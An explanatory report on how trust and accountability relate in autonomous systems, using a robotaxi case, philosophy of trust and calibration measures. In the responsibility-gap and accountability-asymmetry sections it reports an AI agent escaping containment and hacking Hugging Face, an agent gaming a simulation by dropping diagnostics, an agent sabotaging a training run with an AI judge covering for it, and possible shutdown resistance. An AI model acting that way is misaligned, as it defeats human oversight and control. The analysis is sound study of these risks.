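# Trust and accountability in autonomous systems: which supports which

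## What trust and accountability mean, and what is being asked

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, software agents that change settings on a company's computers, and programs that decide who gets a public benefit. Policymakers usually ask for accountability, meaning roughly that somebody must explain what the system did and face consequences for it, and they expect public trust to follow. The European Commission's expert group on AI lists accountability among seven requirements for "Trustworthy AI". *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) found the same expectation across the research literature. Trust comes up in 57 papers, about a quarter of the total, from a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, yet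 researchers often leave the word undefined. A rival view holds that accountability works only where people already trust those who give the accounts and those who receive them. If that is right, a government that sets up inspections and hearings to win over a distrustful public may fail, because these need the public's trust in order to work.

In a hypothetical case, a firm runs driverless taxis in a city under a permit that a regulator issued and can revoke. Late one evening, a passenger orders a taxi. The car stops at some roadworks because its software cannot choose a route, and it sends a suggested path to a remote operator, an employee who watches over several cars at once. The operator glances at the screen and approves the path. The car pulls out and passes so close to a pedestrian that the pedestrian jumps back onto the kerb. The pedestrian has never ridden in one of these taxis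 and does not want to.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. Researchers on machines tend to cite the definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004): "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

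The definitions differ on what can be trusted, which matters for taxis. Mayer and colleagues had in mind a party that seems to act with a will of its own. They write that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the rain. On their definition, the passenger clearly can trust the firm but may only be taking a risk on the car. Lee and See's "agent" can be a machine, though whether machines are fit objects of trust is disputed. For this report, it is enough that both definitions treat trust as an attitude of willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on what one expects of it. That expectation is always about something in particular, so, as Mayer and colleagues point out, "Do you trust them?" needs completing with "to do what?" The passenger may trust the car to stay in its lane but not to get round roadworks, and may trust the firm's engineers while doubting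 what its press office says after a crash.

Reliance is the behaviour of letting a system's output or action stand, whatever one's attitude to the system. The passenger relies on the taxi by sitting in it, and the operator relied on it by approving the path. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs to attitude to intention to action, which other factors can break, such as lack of time or the effort of switching the automation on. In Mayer and colleagues' model, people compare their trust with the risk they see and act only if the trust is greater. That would explain why someone might ride to work in a driverless taxi every day but refuse to send a child alone in one, while trusting it equally in both cases.

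Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the trusted party that would make trust well placed, such as competence, honesty and reliability. Mayer and colleagues sort these into ability, benevolence (wishing the other person well, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles that the other person accepts). For the taxi firm, ability means cars that drive well, and integrity means something like reporting crashes honestly. Benevolence is harder to identify because the firm profits from each mile it drives. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, also distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, since a system can have either without the other.

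Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. One passenger may trust self-driving taxis but never take one because they do not serve her street, while another may distrust them but take one because the last train has gone. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much after advice from either. People may also reject a trustworthy system. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who undermined the potential gains from automated controllers by refusing to use them. They also describe the opposite case, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. People in the field call the crew's mistake over-trust and the operators' mistake under-trust. They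 call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do.

Behaviour is therefore weak evidence about attitudes. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who fell asleep on the way home and woke to firefighters opening the door. He relied on the car about as completely as anyone can, but he may have been tired rather than trusting. The same doubt applies when a firm presents rising bookings as rising trust. Surveys measure attitudes more directly, though Everett and colleagues note that many questionnaires mix questions about trust with questions about how capable the system seems.

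### Accountability and its neighbours

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complains that accountability is one of those "golden concepts that no one can be against", and gives it a narrower, usable definition. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The forum may be a court, a regulator, an employer, a parliament or sometimes a journalist. The relation counts as accountability only if the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

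Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think it is enough for the actor to report, justify itself and debate. Bovens sides with those who also require possible sanctions, since otherwise the actor is only handing over information. But he prefers the broader word "consequences", because many ombudsmen get people redress without being able to punish anyone, and because a forum can also reward. The consequences need only be possible, so an actor has still given an account if its forum approves of everything it did.

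California now has a working version of the taxi regulator. Under rules that took effect on July 1, 2026, police can send the manufacturer of a driverless car a "notice of AV noncompliance" for a moving violation, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) investigates, decides what the manufacturer has to put right, and may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit if it cannot. This process has nearly all of Bovens' elements. The explanation is uncertain, since a manufacturer could respond within 72 hours by merely acknowledging the notice, without giving an account of what happened. On consequences, the safety engineer Philip Koopman remarked in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big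 company, but that merely keeping score might be enough to motivate it.

Several words sit close to accountability, and people often swap them for it.

*Transparency* means making information available. If the taxi firm posts its crash figures online, it is transparent, but no particular body has to read them, ask about them or act on them. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability, but not as sufficient for it. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) likewise makes transparency the starting point, and defines it as information that the operator of a system releases before anybody asks.

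*Responsibility* is a looser term than accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) summarises the work of the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who uses it for developers and organisations taking responsibility for their systems, for example by building moral and legal values into the design at every stage. An engineer at the taxi firm can do that for years without owing anyone an explanation. Conversely, in what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, the head of an organisation answers to the outside world for errors that somebody far below made.

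*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, so it is one possible consequence within accountability. It can also operate alone. If the car had struck the pedestrian, an insurer might have paid under a no-fault scheme without anyone giving an explanation. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, says that liability gives firms a reason to prevent and repair harm, but that it arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact" unless firms turn it into controls and records beforehand.

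*Control* is broader than accountability. The California rules let local officials use geofencing, a digital boundary on a map, to keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency. This directs the cars in advance and requires no justification. Accountability mostly concerns past conduct, though Bovens adds that actors who expect tough questioning later often adjust their conduct now.

### Who trusts whom, and who answers to whom

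Knowles and colleagues divide the people who trust a system into users, who knowingly work with it; subjects, whom it affects without their choosing it; and controllers, who develop, buy, monitor or regulate it. They also distinguish between trust in the technology, in the organisation behind it, and in the wider structure of laws and oversight. The parties in the taxi city fit these categories roughly as follows.

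| Party | Trusts, or has to decide whether to trust | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger (user) | The car to drive safely; the firm to maintain it and be honest about faults; the regulator to have checked | The firm, for little more than the fare and any damage |
| Pedestrian (subject) | The same car, firm and regulator, without having chosen any of them | Police and courts, under ordinary traffic law |
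| Remote operator (user, at work) | The car's sensors and suggestions; the firm to judge mistakes fairly | The firm, as employer; possibly a court |
| Firm (controller) | The operator to pay attention; the regulator to judge evenly | The regulator and the courts; informally, customers and the press |
| Regulator (controller) | The firm to report truthfully | The legislature and the courts; through them, the public |

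The car appears only in the middle column. People may trust it, but it is not accountable to anyone, and DeBardeleben argues that the consequences of its actions fall on the people and institutions around it. In practice, people's trust in the machine and their trust in its owner overlap. Knowles and colleagues cite evidence that when people lose trust in an algorithm, they also lose trust in the organisation behind it, and DeBardeleben observes that a patient's confidence in a physician is partly confidence in the hospital, the profession and the law.

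The pedestrian is in the weakest position. Public trust is the trust of people who neither built nor operate a system, which includes the pedestrian, who can avoid relying on the system only by staying off the street. The firm also doesn't answer to the pedestrian directly. Bovens (2005) accepted that a forum could be as diffuse as the general public, but in the later article he doubts that such arrangements amount to full accountability, because the power to judge and sanction is often missing. The pedestrian mostly depends on the regulator to ask questions on the public's behalf.

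A regulator is the forum to which firms answer, and it is also an account-giver to the legislature. The California DMV has both roles in a State Assembly hearing paper. Legislators met to examine its part in collecting data about driverless cars and its new enforcement tools.

Inside the firm there is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The operator approved the path, but programmers wrote the software that suggested it, and a manager decided how many cars one operator should watch. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual for what he or she did. California's notices go to the manufacturer, so the DMV does not have to find the individual at fault. A California DMV (2025) draft of the rules also required the manufacturer to meet the training and qualification requirements for remote staff. The operator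 still answers to the firm for relying on the car's suggestion.

### The possible answers

Greiling (2014) reviewed the literature on public services in *Accountability and Trust* and concluded that the relation between trust and accountability is "far from straightforward". One difficulty is that an answer about which supports the other can hold for a passenger's trust in the car but fail for a pedestrian's trust in the regulator. Five answers are worth testing.

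Most policy assumes that accountability produces trust. Williams and colleagues explain how it might. If a firm must answer for harm, investigators find out what went wrong and can stop it recurring, and the people running the system have a reason to take care. Harm falls, and people can then use the system with more trust. *Designing for Accountable Agents* reports that the computer scientist Michael Winikoff lists three prerequisites of trust in autonomous systems: recourse, explanation, and checks that the system behaves as it should. If people trusted the taxi firm more after learning that it answers to a regulator, even though its cars drove no better than before, that would be evidence that accountability produces trust. The effect Williams and colleagues describe would appear more slowly, as accidents fell. In both cases, a regulator that can revoke a permit should increase trust more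 than one that can only write letters.

Trust may instead be what makes accountability workable. New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General (2019) says that public accountability helps to maintain trust but, citing Greiling, adds that accountability needs some existing trust to be effective. In the taxi city, a firm that expects the regulator to twist its words will send lawyers' letters instead of explanations, and a pedestrian who thinks the regulator is under the firm's influence will not believe a finding that the car was safe. If so, the same rules should produce franker reports, and verdicts that more people believe, in places where trust was higher before the rules came in.

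Trust and accountability could also strengthen each other. In Mayer and colleagues' model, when someone takes a risk on another person and it turns out well, they think better of that person and trust them more the next time. If this feedback loop extends to accountability, the firm would admit the near miss, the regulator would respond fairly, the firm would disclose more the next time, and residents who follow all this would become readier to believe both. The loop could just as easily weaken trust and accountability. Establishing it would require observing the same parties over time, rather than surveying them once, and finding that changes in trust precede changes in how well firms give accounts, and that the reverse also happens.

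Trust and accountability may instead substitute for each other. Mayer and colleagues write that people can cooperate without trust when somebody powerful will punish bad behaviour, and Lee and See say that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". If so, strict oversight should keep people riding even where they trust the firm very little, and extra checks should add little where trust is already high. Extra checks might even do harm. *The Double-Edged Sword of Accountability*, a theoretical paper, proposes that organisations can lower public trust by demonstrating their accountability, and that formal demonstrations are likely to do more damage than informal ones when trust in institutions is high. Bovens notes that demands for accountability to the public arise in reaction to a perceived lack of trust, so heavy accountability and low trust will often appear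 together even if the accountability is slowly building trust.

The remaining possibility is that trust and accountability have a shared cause. The Office of the Auditor-General ties both trust and effective accountability to honesty, competence and reliability. When its deputy head asked 191 public officials in 2018 whether poor performance or poor behaviour did more damage to public trust, 176 said behaviour, though this shows only what officials believe. An honest and competent taxi firm would earn trust and also give good accounts of itself, so trust and accountability would increase or decrease together without either causing the other. In that case, the link between them should disappear among firms that are equally honest and competent, and stricter regulation of a dishonest firm should not change trust in it unless the firm itself changes.

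## Whether a machine can be trusted or held to account

A driverless taxi cannot be held to account, and some philosophers think it cannot be trusted either. On their view, a passenger can only rely on the taxi, as people rely on a lift, and the European Commission's phrase "Trustworthy AI" rests on a confusion. One argument for this view treats accountability as part of what trust is. If that were right, accountability could not be something separate that produces trust.

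### Why people might only be able to rely on machines

In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Somebody whom a person trusts can betray that person, whereas something a person merely relies on can only disappoint.
2. Betrayal can come only from something that is capable of goodwill, or that people can hold responsible, or that has taken on a commitment.
3. Machines have no goodwill and take on no commitments, and people cannot hold them responsible.
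4. So people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

The distinction between betrayal and disappointment comes from Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits, not on his goodwill towards them. She adds that people often continue to rely on others after they have stopped trusting them. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, for example, customers may still have to buy there and count on new security guards to deter poisoners.

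Philosophers disagree about what makes betrayal possible, which is why the second premise offers alternatives. For Baier it is goodwill. Richard Holton (1994) focused on the person who trusts, and argued that trusting includes a readiness to hold the other party responsible, so that a failure feels like a betrayal. For Katherine Hawley (2014) it is commitment. She holds that a person trusts somebody to do something if he thinks she is committed to doing it and counts on her to follow through. Tallant's *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (2022) starts from this definition. Hawley imagines two armed strangers who meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows that no truce holds. Each can try to predict whether the other will shoot, but neither has promised anything, even implicitly, so Hawley thinks that trust and distrust are both inappropriate.

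*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) grants that an AI system can be competent, that people can have confidence in it, and that they are vulnerable to what it does, but argues that it cannot care that somebody is counting on it and that it makes no sense to blame it. Ryan retells the philosopher Herman Tavani's story about a future car whose robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its software left it no alternative. According to Ryan, people can still predict what an AI system will do from its past performance, which some theorists call trust and he calls reliance. He illustrates the difference with Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Staff who know this can rely on him but don't trust him, so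 he can disappoint them but not betray them.

Bryson (2018) argues in *No One Should Trust AI* that trust is a relationship between peers, and that people and software are not peers. This seems weak, since infants trust their parents, who are not their peers. Her better argument is that nobody should need to trust AI, because engineers can build it so that investigators can find out what it did, and courts can then hold the people behind it to account. For every death that a driverless car had caused by 2018, she wrote, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did.

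*Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, distinguishes two criticisms of trusting AI, that it is conceptually confused and that it is dangerous, and rejects both. Ryan makes both criticisms, since he also thinks that calling a machine trustworthy lets the companies behind it deny responsibility for what it does.

The third premise is the most exposed to technical change. Karen Jones, who also bases trust on goodwill, allowed for artificial agents when she wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). Ryan confined his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. An AI agent can now write to the person who gave it a job that it will ask before deleting anything. If an employee wrote this, it would be a commitment in Hawley's sense, which includes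 trivial commitments and those that come with a role. Whether it is a commitment when software writes it may depend on whether anyone can hold the software to it, which is a question about accountability.

### Whether a thinner notion of trust is enough

Tallant thinks Hawley's definition fails even for people and companies. He imagines a host who orders food for a work dinner and then learns that the caterer is sincere but incompetent. She still believes the caterer has a commitment to deliver on time, and still relies on it because it is too late to change her plans, but she no longer trusts it. He proposes that trusting someone to do something means believing that they ought to do it and that they would do it if called upon. A machine seems to meet the "ought" condition more easily than the "commitment" condition, since people readily say that a brake ought to work.

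Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They derive a machine's obligations from its functions, so it doesn't need feelings to be trustworthy. Some functions come from what the designer intended. Others come from the history that explains why things of that kind still exist, as hearts exist because they pumped blood. Where the two conflict, history takes priority. Suppose a designer deliberately builds a cancer-detecting program that cannot recognise the simplest tumours. The program works as designed, but it is untrustworthy, since programs of that kind exist because they find tumours.

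In *Trustworthy AI*, a later reply to critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) address betrayal directly, using another of Hawley's examples, a man who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can predict that he will, but he does not owe them sandwiches, so they have no right to feel betrayed if he stops. Kelp and Simion conclude that betrayal requires an entitlement to expect something, and they think people have such entitlements towards machines because machines have functions. If betrayal requires more than that, they see no reason to make it the test of trust. People often say that they trust their own car and distrust a neighbour's run-down one, and anyone whose theory implies that they are all mistaken needs to explain why.

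However, this notion of trustworthiness may be too easy to satisfy. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that it extends beyond cases like cancer detection. One of his examples is YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that such a system would be trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, and that this is the right result. Their reply is consistent, but it doesn't address what viewers want to know when they ask whether to trust the recommendations.

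Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, keeps more of the moral content of trust. On his account, a doctor trusts a program when she lets it settle a question she would otherwise settle herself, such as which patients are likely to need readmission, because she expects it to answer well and thinks that it should. The resulting moral obligation concerns the program, but the people who developed and deployed it bear that obligation. The doctor need not know who they are, just as somebody quarantined at home can come to trust a parcel courier without ever seeing that person.

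In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) use a much thinner notion, "trust as anti-monitoring", which links trust in an AI system to how much its user needs to monitor it. Nickel objects that, under an earlier version of this notion, a doctor who stops checking a program has only herself to blame if it then fails.

These accounts differ over a navigation aid that fails its user. *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) describes a sailor who steers by her compass and reaches the wrong shore, perhaps because iron nails pulled the needle away from north. On Ryan's account, she can feel disappointed with the compass, and betrayed by the boatbuilder if he knew about the nails. That seems right, since she cannot ask the compass to explain itself and it would be odd to forgive it. The case is harder for Kelp and Simion, who say that a device ought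 to fulfil its function when it is working normally in normal conditions. A compass surrounded by iron is arguably not in normal conditions, so it may have met all its obligations even though the sailor reached the wrong shore.

Suppose a phone app sends drivers on longer routes past shops that pay the app's maker. A driver who found out would have good reason to feel betrayed, even though the app did exactly what its designers wanted, but the grievance would be against the firm. The discovery would probably also damage trust more than an honest mistake would, since Devitt reports research suggesting that a single failure of integrity can destroy trust in a way that a single incompetent act does not.

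Nickel's account fits both cases best because it allows us to say that the sailor and the driver trusted a device, and it explains why they would complain to a person or a firm. Ryan could describe the same facts as reliance on the device combined with trust in its maker, so his disagreement with Nickel about whether people can trust machines is mostly about the word "trust". Their substantive disagreement is about the danger of talking about trust in AI. Ryan fears that such talk will let companies escape responsibility, while Nickel suspects that confusion about who is responsible comes more from the number of people who design, deploy and maintain these systems. How people assign blame in practice is an empirical question that a definition of trust can't settle.

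### The responsibility gap

If people cannot blame the machine, they will look for a human to blame, and there may not be one who deserves it. Andreas Matthias (2004) called this the responsibility gap and argued that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control. A machine that learns can keep changing after it leaves its makers, and then neither they nor its user can fully predict or control what it does. The machine itself is not the kind of thing that can take responsibility. Ryan quotes Matthias as saying that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them.

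In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the programmers or the commander for the machine's decision, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

Ryan replies that a firm which sells a product it cannot fully control has chosen to do so, and owes the public the same care as any other manufacturer. He thinks it would be absurd for a manufacturer to blame a highly automated car's autonomy for a crash caused by a fault in its decision-making software. Bryson adds that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the brains of the people who work in them are far harder to inspect than software. Societies do this by keeping records of who did what and why. She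 opposes making AI systems legal persons to fill the gap in accountability. Such a system, she says, would be "the ultimate shell company", since corrupt firms could shift their obligations onto something that no penalty can hurt.

In July 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, an AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DeBardeleben recounts that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and that no human had directed each step. In that respect, the incident resembles the cases Matthias had in mind. But OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced hacking, had made it less likely to refuse such tasks, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore thinks that people who say the model "went rogue" are looking for accountability in the wrong place. If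 OpenAI's choices are enough to make it answerable, the lack of step-by-step control does not leave a gap in accountability.

The replies to Matthias work well against the claim that nobody is answerable, but less well against the claim that nobody deserves blame for a particular act. Accountability in Bovens' sense does not require the actor to have controlled every step, so California can send its notices to the manufacturer. But a firm can answer for an act without being guilty of it, and people who want a culprit may blame the nearest human, such as the remote operator who approved the taxi's path. Bryson's solution also depends on good records, and she concedes that not all AI is built to the standard of driverless cars. A gap can still arise where nobody kept logs or where the law does not specify who must answer.

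### Accountability asymmetry

DeBardeleben accepts that organisations remain answerable but thinks this leaves a problem unsolved, which he calls accountability asymmetry. When an AI system does harm, the consequences reach the people and institutions around it, but not the component that selected the action. Unlike a responsibility gap, this asymmetry exists even when a firm answers for everything.

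DeBardeleben's main example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could make the run finish by loosening the tolerance for numerical errors, or by dropping the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. A scientist considering the same shortcut knows that it may harm her later, and this affects her before she decides. The agent may correctly predict that the shortcut will hide a problem and still take it, if the deployment's reward for finishing is strong enough. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but DeBardeleben considers this engineering feedback rather than accountability, because the agent had no job or professional standing to lose.

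Society regulates the firms that make and use autopilots and medical devices, rather than holding the devices themselves to account, and this may be enough. DeBardeleben says this is partly right and that his argument depends on it, but he distinguishes "who pays after failure" from what stops a bad action from going through. Liability affects the agent's choice only through what the firm builds beforehand, such as narrow permissions, permanent logs and a way to undo changes. He also recommends "engineered heterogeneity", meaning that the process proposing an action should never be its only approver and auditor. The reviewer has to be different enough to catch what the proposer missed. He reports that in one simulated experiment by the AI company Anthropic, an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report this because it shared the agent's objection.

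Another objection is that future AI systems might have a lasting interest in their own operation or reputation, and so respond to penalties much as people do. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible in principle, but says that most deployed systems have no durable preferences about themselves and that any continuity they have is usually in the software around them. He also doubts that creating such preferences would be safe. A system with a strong drive to preserve itself might resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority, which would "convert a delegation problem into an evasion problem". Penalties would deter it only if people could impose them reliably without giving it new reasons to escape control. This argument about safety is the stronger reply because it doesn't depend on what current systems are like. The Anthropic experiment suggests that agents can already act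 on something like preferences, though opposing a training run is different from minding being caught.

DeBardeleben may overstate how unusual the asymmetry is. Regulators regularly hold companies to account, even though a company cannot feel shame or go to prison. This works because people inside the company care about its money, its permits and their own jobs, and can change what it does next. Engineers and managers do the same for an AI system, though they may be further from each decision. The difference between a company and an AI system could then be one of degree, depending on how quickly and reliably penalizing the people changes what the company or system does next. If an agent takes thousands of actions before anyone checks them, a penalty may change its behavior too slowly to matter.

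### Whether accountability is part of trust

Holton's version of the argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to build trust through accountability. If trusting somebody includes being ready to hold them responsible, then a passenger who trusts the taxi firm already treats it as owing her an explanation when something goes wrong. Accountability would be part of her trust, not a separate cause of it. A survey that found the two together would not be evidence that one causes the other. It would also follow that nobody can trust the car, since nobody can hold it to account.

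But this confuses readiness to hold someone responsible, which is an attitude of the person who trusts, with accountability, which is a relation between an actor and a forum. Either can exist without the other. Friends trust each other without any forum. Potter's employer is accountable to the law, but his staff do not trust him. The pedestrian whom the taxi nearly hit may be ready to blame the firm but find that no official body will hear the complaint. So even if Holton is right about trust, creating a regulator could still raise or lower people's trust in the firm.

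The implication also disappears on other definitions of trust. Hawley's includes a belief about commitments but no readiness to impose consequences. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which doesn't involve holding anyone to account either and requires so little that people can plausibly have it towards a car. Baier's account has the opposite implication to Holton's, because she treats counting on somebody's fear of punishment as reliance rather than trust. On her account, a passenger who feels safe only because the regulator can revoke the firm's permit does not yet trust the firm. Heavy enforcement might make trust harder to establish, because outsiders could no longer tell whether the firm behaves well out of goodwill or fear.

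Bryson treats accountability as a replacement for trust in AI. Nickel replies that it can support trust. When somebody gets calmly into a driverless car, he argues, their trust helps to explain the calm, and the accountability of manufacturers "may tilt the balance toward trust". His example shows a further difficulty with machines, because people trust the car but the manufacturer is accountable. The manufacturer's accountability therefore cannot be part of their trust in the car, though it may well be a cause of it.

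## Calibrated trust: what it is and how it is measured

Holding a manufacturer accountable may lead passengers to trust its cars more, but this helps them only if the cars deserve the extra trust. Passengers who had been avoiding a safe car would benefit, while those who already trusted a poor one too much would be in more danger. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare people's trust with what the car can do. This is difficult because trust is an attitude they cannot observe directly, and because a system that does one job well may do another badly.

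### From the pasteurisation plant to a definition

The idea of calibrating trust came from research on industrial automation. In 1987 the psychologist Bonnie Muir argued that operators' trust should match what the machine can do. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), Muir wanted designers to make a machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive and to correct poorly calibrated trust. Muir also expected trust in machines to grow as it does between people, starting with predictability and ending in faith. But when Muir and Neville Moray tested this in 1996, operators who had read what the automation was for began with faith. Lee and See conclude that people base their trust on the information they have at the time.

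Moray also supervised the dissertation of Lee (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which followed trust from trial to trial. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could control parts of the process by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in themselves. A fault in a controller affected trust for several trials. Lee and See describe the effect as exponential, meaning it is largest straight after the fault and then shrinks by a constant proportion each trial. For example, if a fault lowers an operator's trust by 20 points and half of the loss remains after each trial, the loss is 10 points after one trial and 5 after two.

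Lee then built a time-series model, in which each trial depends partly on earlier ones. It combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias for or against automation, and accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three controllers. That is a very good fit for a psychological model, though the individual biases explain part of it. The model predicts only how much operators relied on a controller, not whether they were right to.

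Operators in these experiments checked the controllers they distrusted more often than the ones they trusted. Over-trust can therefore sustain itself, because people are slow to notice the failures of a machine they seldom check. Under-trust can also sustain itself because, as Lee and See point out, an operator who has switched a controller off cannot see that it has started working properly again. The details of this early work call for some caution, since a 2021 attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's pasteurisation study failed, according to FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

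In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two behaviours that can result from poorly calibrated trust. Misuse is relying on automation in conditions it cannot handle, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. An example of disuse is a driver ignoring a good navigation system after one wrong turn. Over-trust tends to lead to misuse and under-trust to disuse, but both behaviours have other causes.

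Lee and See distinguish several ways trust can fit or fail to fit a system. The remote operator from the taxi example, who approves paths the car suggests, can illustrate them.

*Calibration* is the match between an operator's trust and a system's capability. If 85 of every 100 paths the system suggests are safe and the operator expects about 85 to be safe, the operator's trust is calibrated.

*Resolution* is how sharply trust changes with a system's capability. Suppose 99% of a self-driving car's paths are safe on dry days and 71% on snowy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. An operator who expects 87% to be safe on dry days and 83% on snowy days is right on average, but dangerously over-trusts the car in snow.

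*Specificity* can be functional or temporal. When functional specificity is high, people trust particular functions rather than the whole system. A passenger might doubt the car only at roadworks, for example. When temporal specificity is high, trust follows capability from moment to moment, so an operator becomes warier when mud covers a camera and relaxes once it is cleaned. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one controller did not reduce operators' trust in others that worked independently, which suggests that people can achieve functional specificity.

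### The reliance threshold

How reliable a system has to be before people should rely on it depends on the stakes. Suppose that relying on it gains B if it succeeds and costs L if it fails, while abstaining yields zero. If it succeeds with probability r, relying on it is worth rB − (1 − r)L on average. This is greater than zero when r(B + L) is greater than L, so a person should rely on the system when

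r > L / (L + B).

If B is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 0.9. At a reliability of 0.95, the average gain is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, while at 0.85 the average loss is 0.5.

Calibration errors therefore matter most near the threshold. A passenger who believes that a car's reliability is 0.99 when it is 0.92 over-trusts the car, but the ride is still worth taking. A much smaller error, such as believing that the reliability is 0.91 when it is 0.89, can lead the passenger to take a ride that is not worth taking.

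The values of B and L also differ between people. The pedestrian gains almost nothing from the taxi, and the threshold rises towards 1 as B shrinks towards zero. A passenger and a pedestrian could share an accurate belief about the car and still reasonably disagree about whether it should be on the road, so public opposition to a reliable system does not prove under-trust.

Accountability can also change the threshold. If a compensation scheme cut the passenger's L from 9 to 4, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.8, though the car would be no safer and the passenger might trust it no more than before. A rise in bookings after such a scheme would therefore not show that accountability produces trust. An employer who punishes operators for approving bad paths raises their L, and so raises their threshold.

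The formula assumes that the alternative to relying on the system is worth nothing, but often the person could do the job themselves. If they would succeed with probability s, and the stakes are the same either way, then B and L cancel out and they should rely on the system whenever r is greater than s. The operators in the pasteurisation plant behaved roughly like this, tending to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low.

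The operator can also check. If a check involves a loss of c and catches every failure in time to abstain, skipping it makes sense only when (1 − r)L is less than c. With r at 0.95 and L at 9, the check is worth making unless c is more than 0.45. An operator who checks only some of the paths may be making a sensible trade-off, and one missed failure does not prove over-trust.

### Two rates for taking advice

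The threshold concerns a system's average reliability, but people can accept some of its advice and reject the rest. In a typical experiment, a participant answers a question, sees what an AI system recommends and then gives a final answer. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they reject wrong advice when their first answer was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, includes these rates among the main approaches.

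| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | Relative AI reliance: 0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | Relative self-reliance: 0.40 |

This user switched in 75% of the cases where the advice was right and 60% of the cases where it was wrong, so she was only slightly able to tell good advice from bad. She ended up with the right answer in 19 of the 30 cases. If she had followed the advice every time, she would have got 20 right, but she would have accepted all of the wrong advice as well as all of the right advice. Accuracy alone would make always following the advice look like the better strategy, which is a good reason to report both rates.

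The two rates also show that explanations can lead people to follow more bad advice as well as more good advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case. But they lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation.

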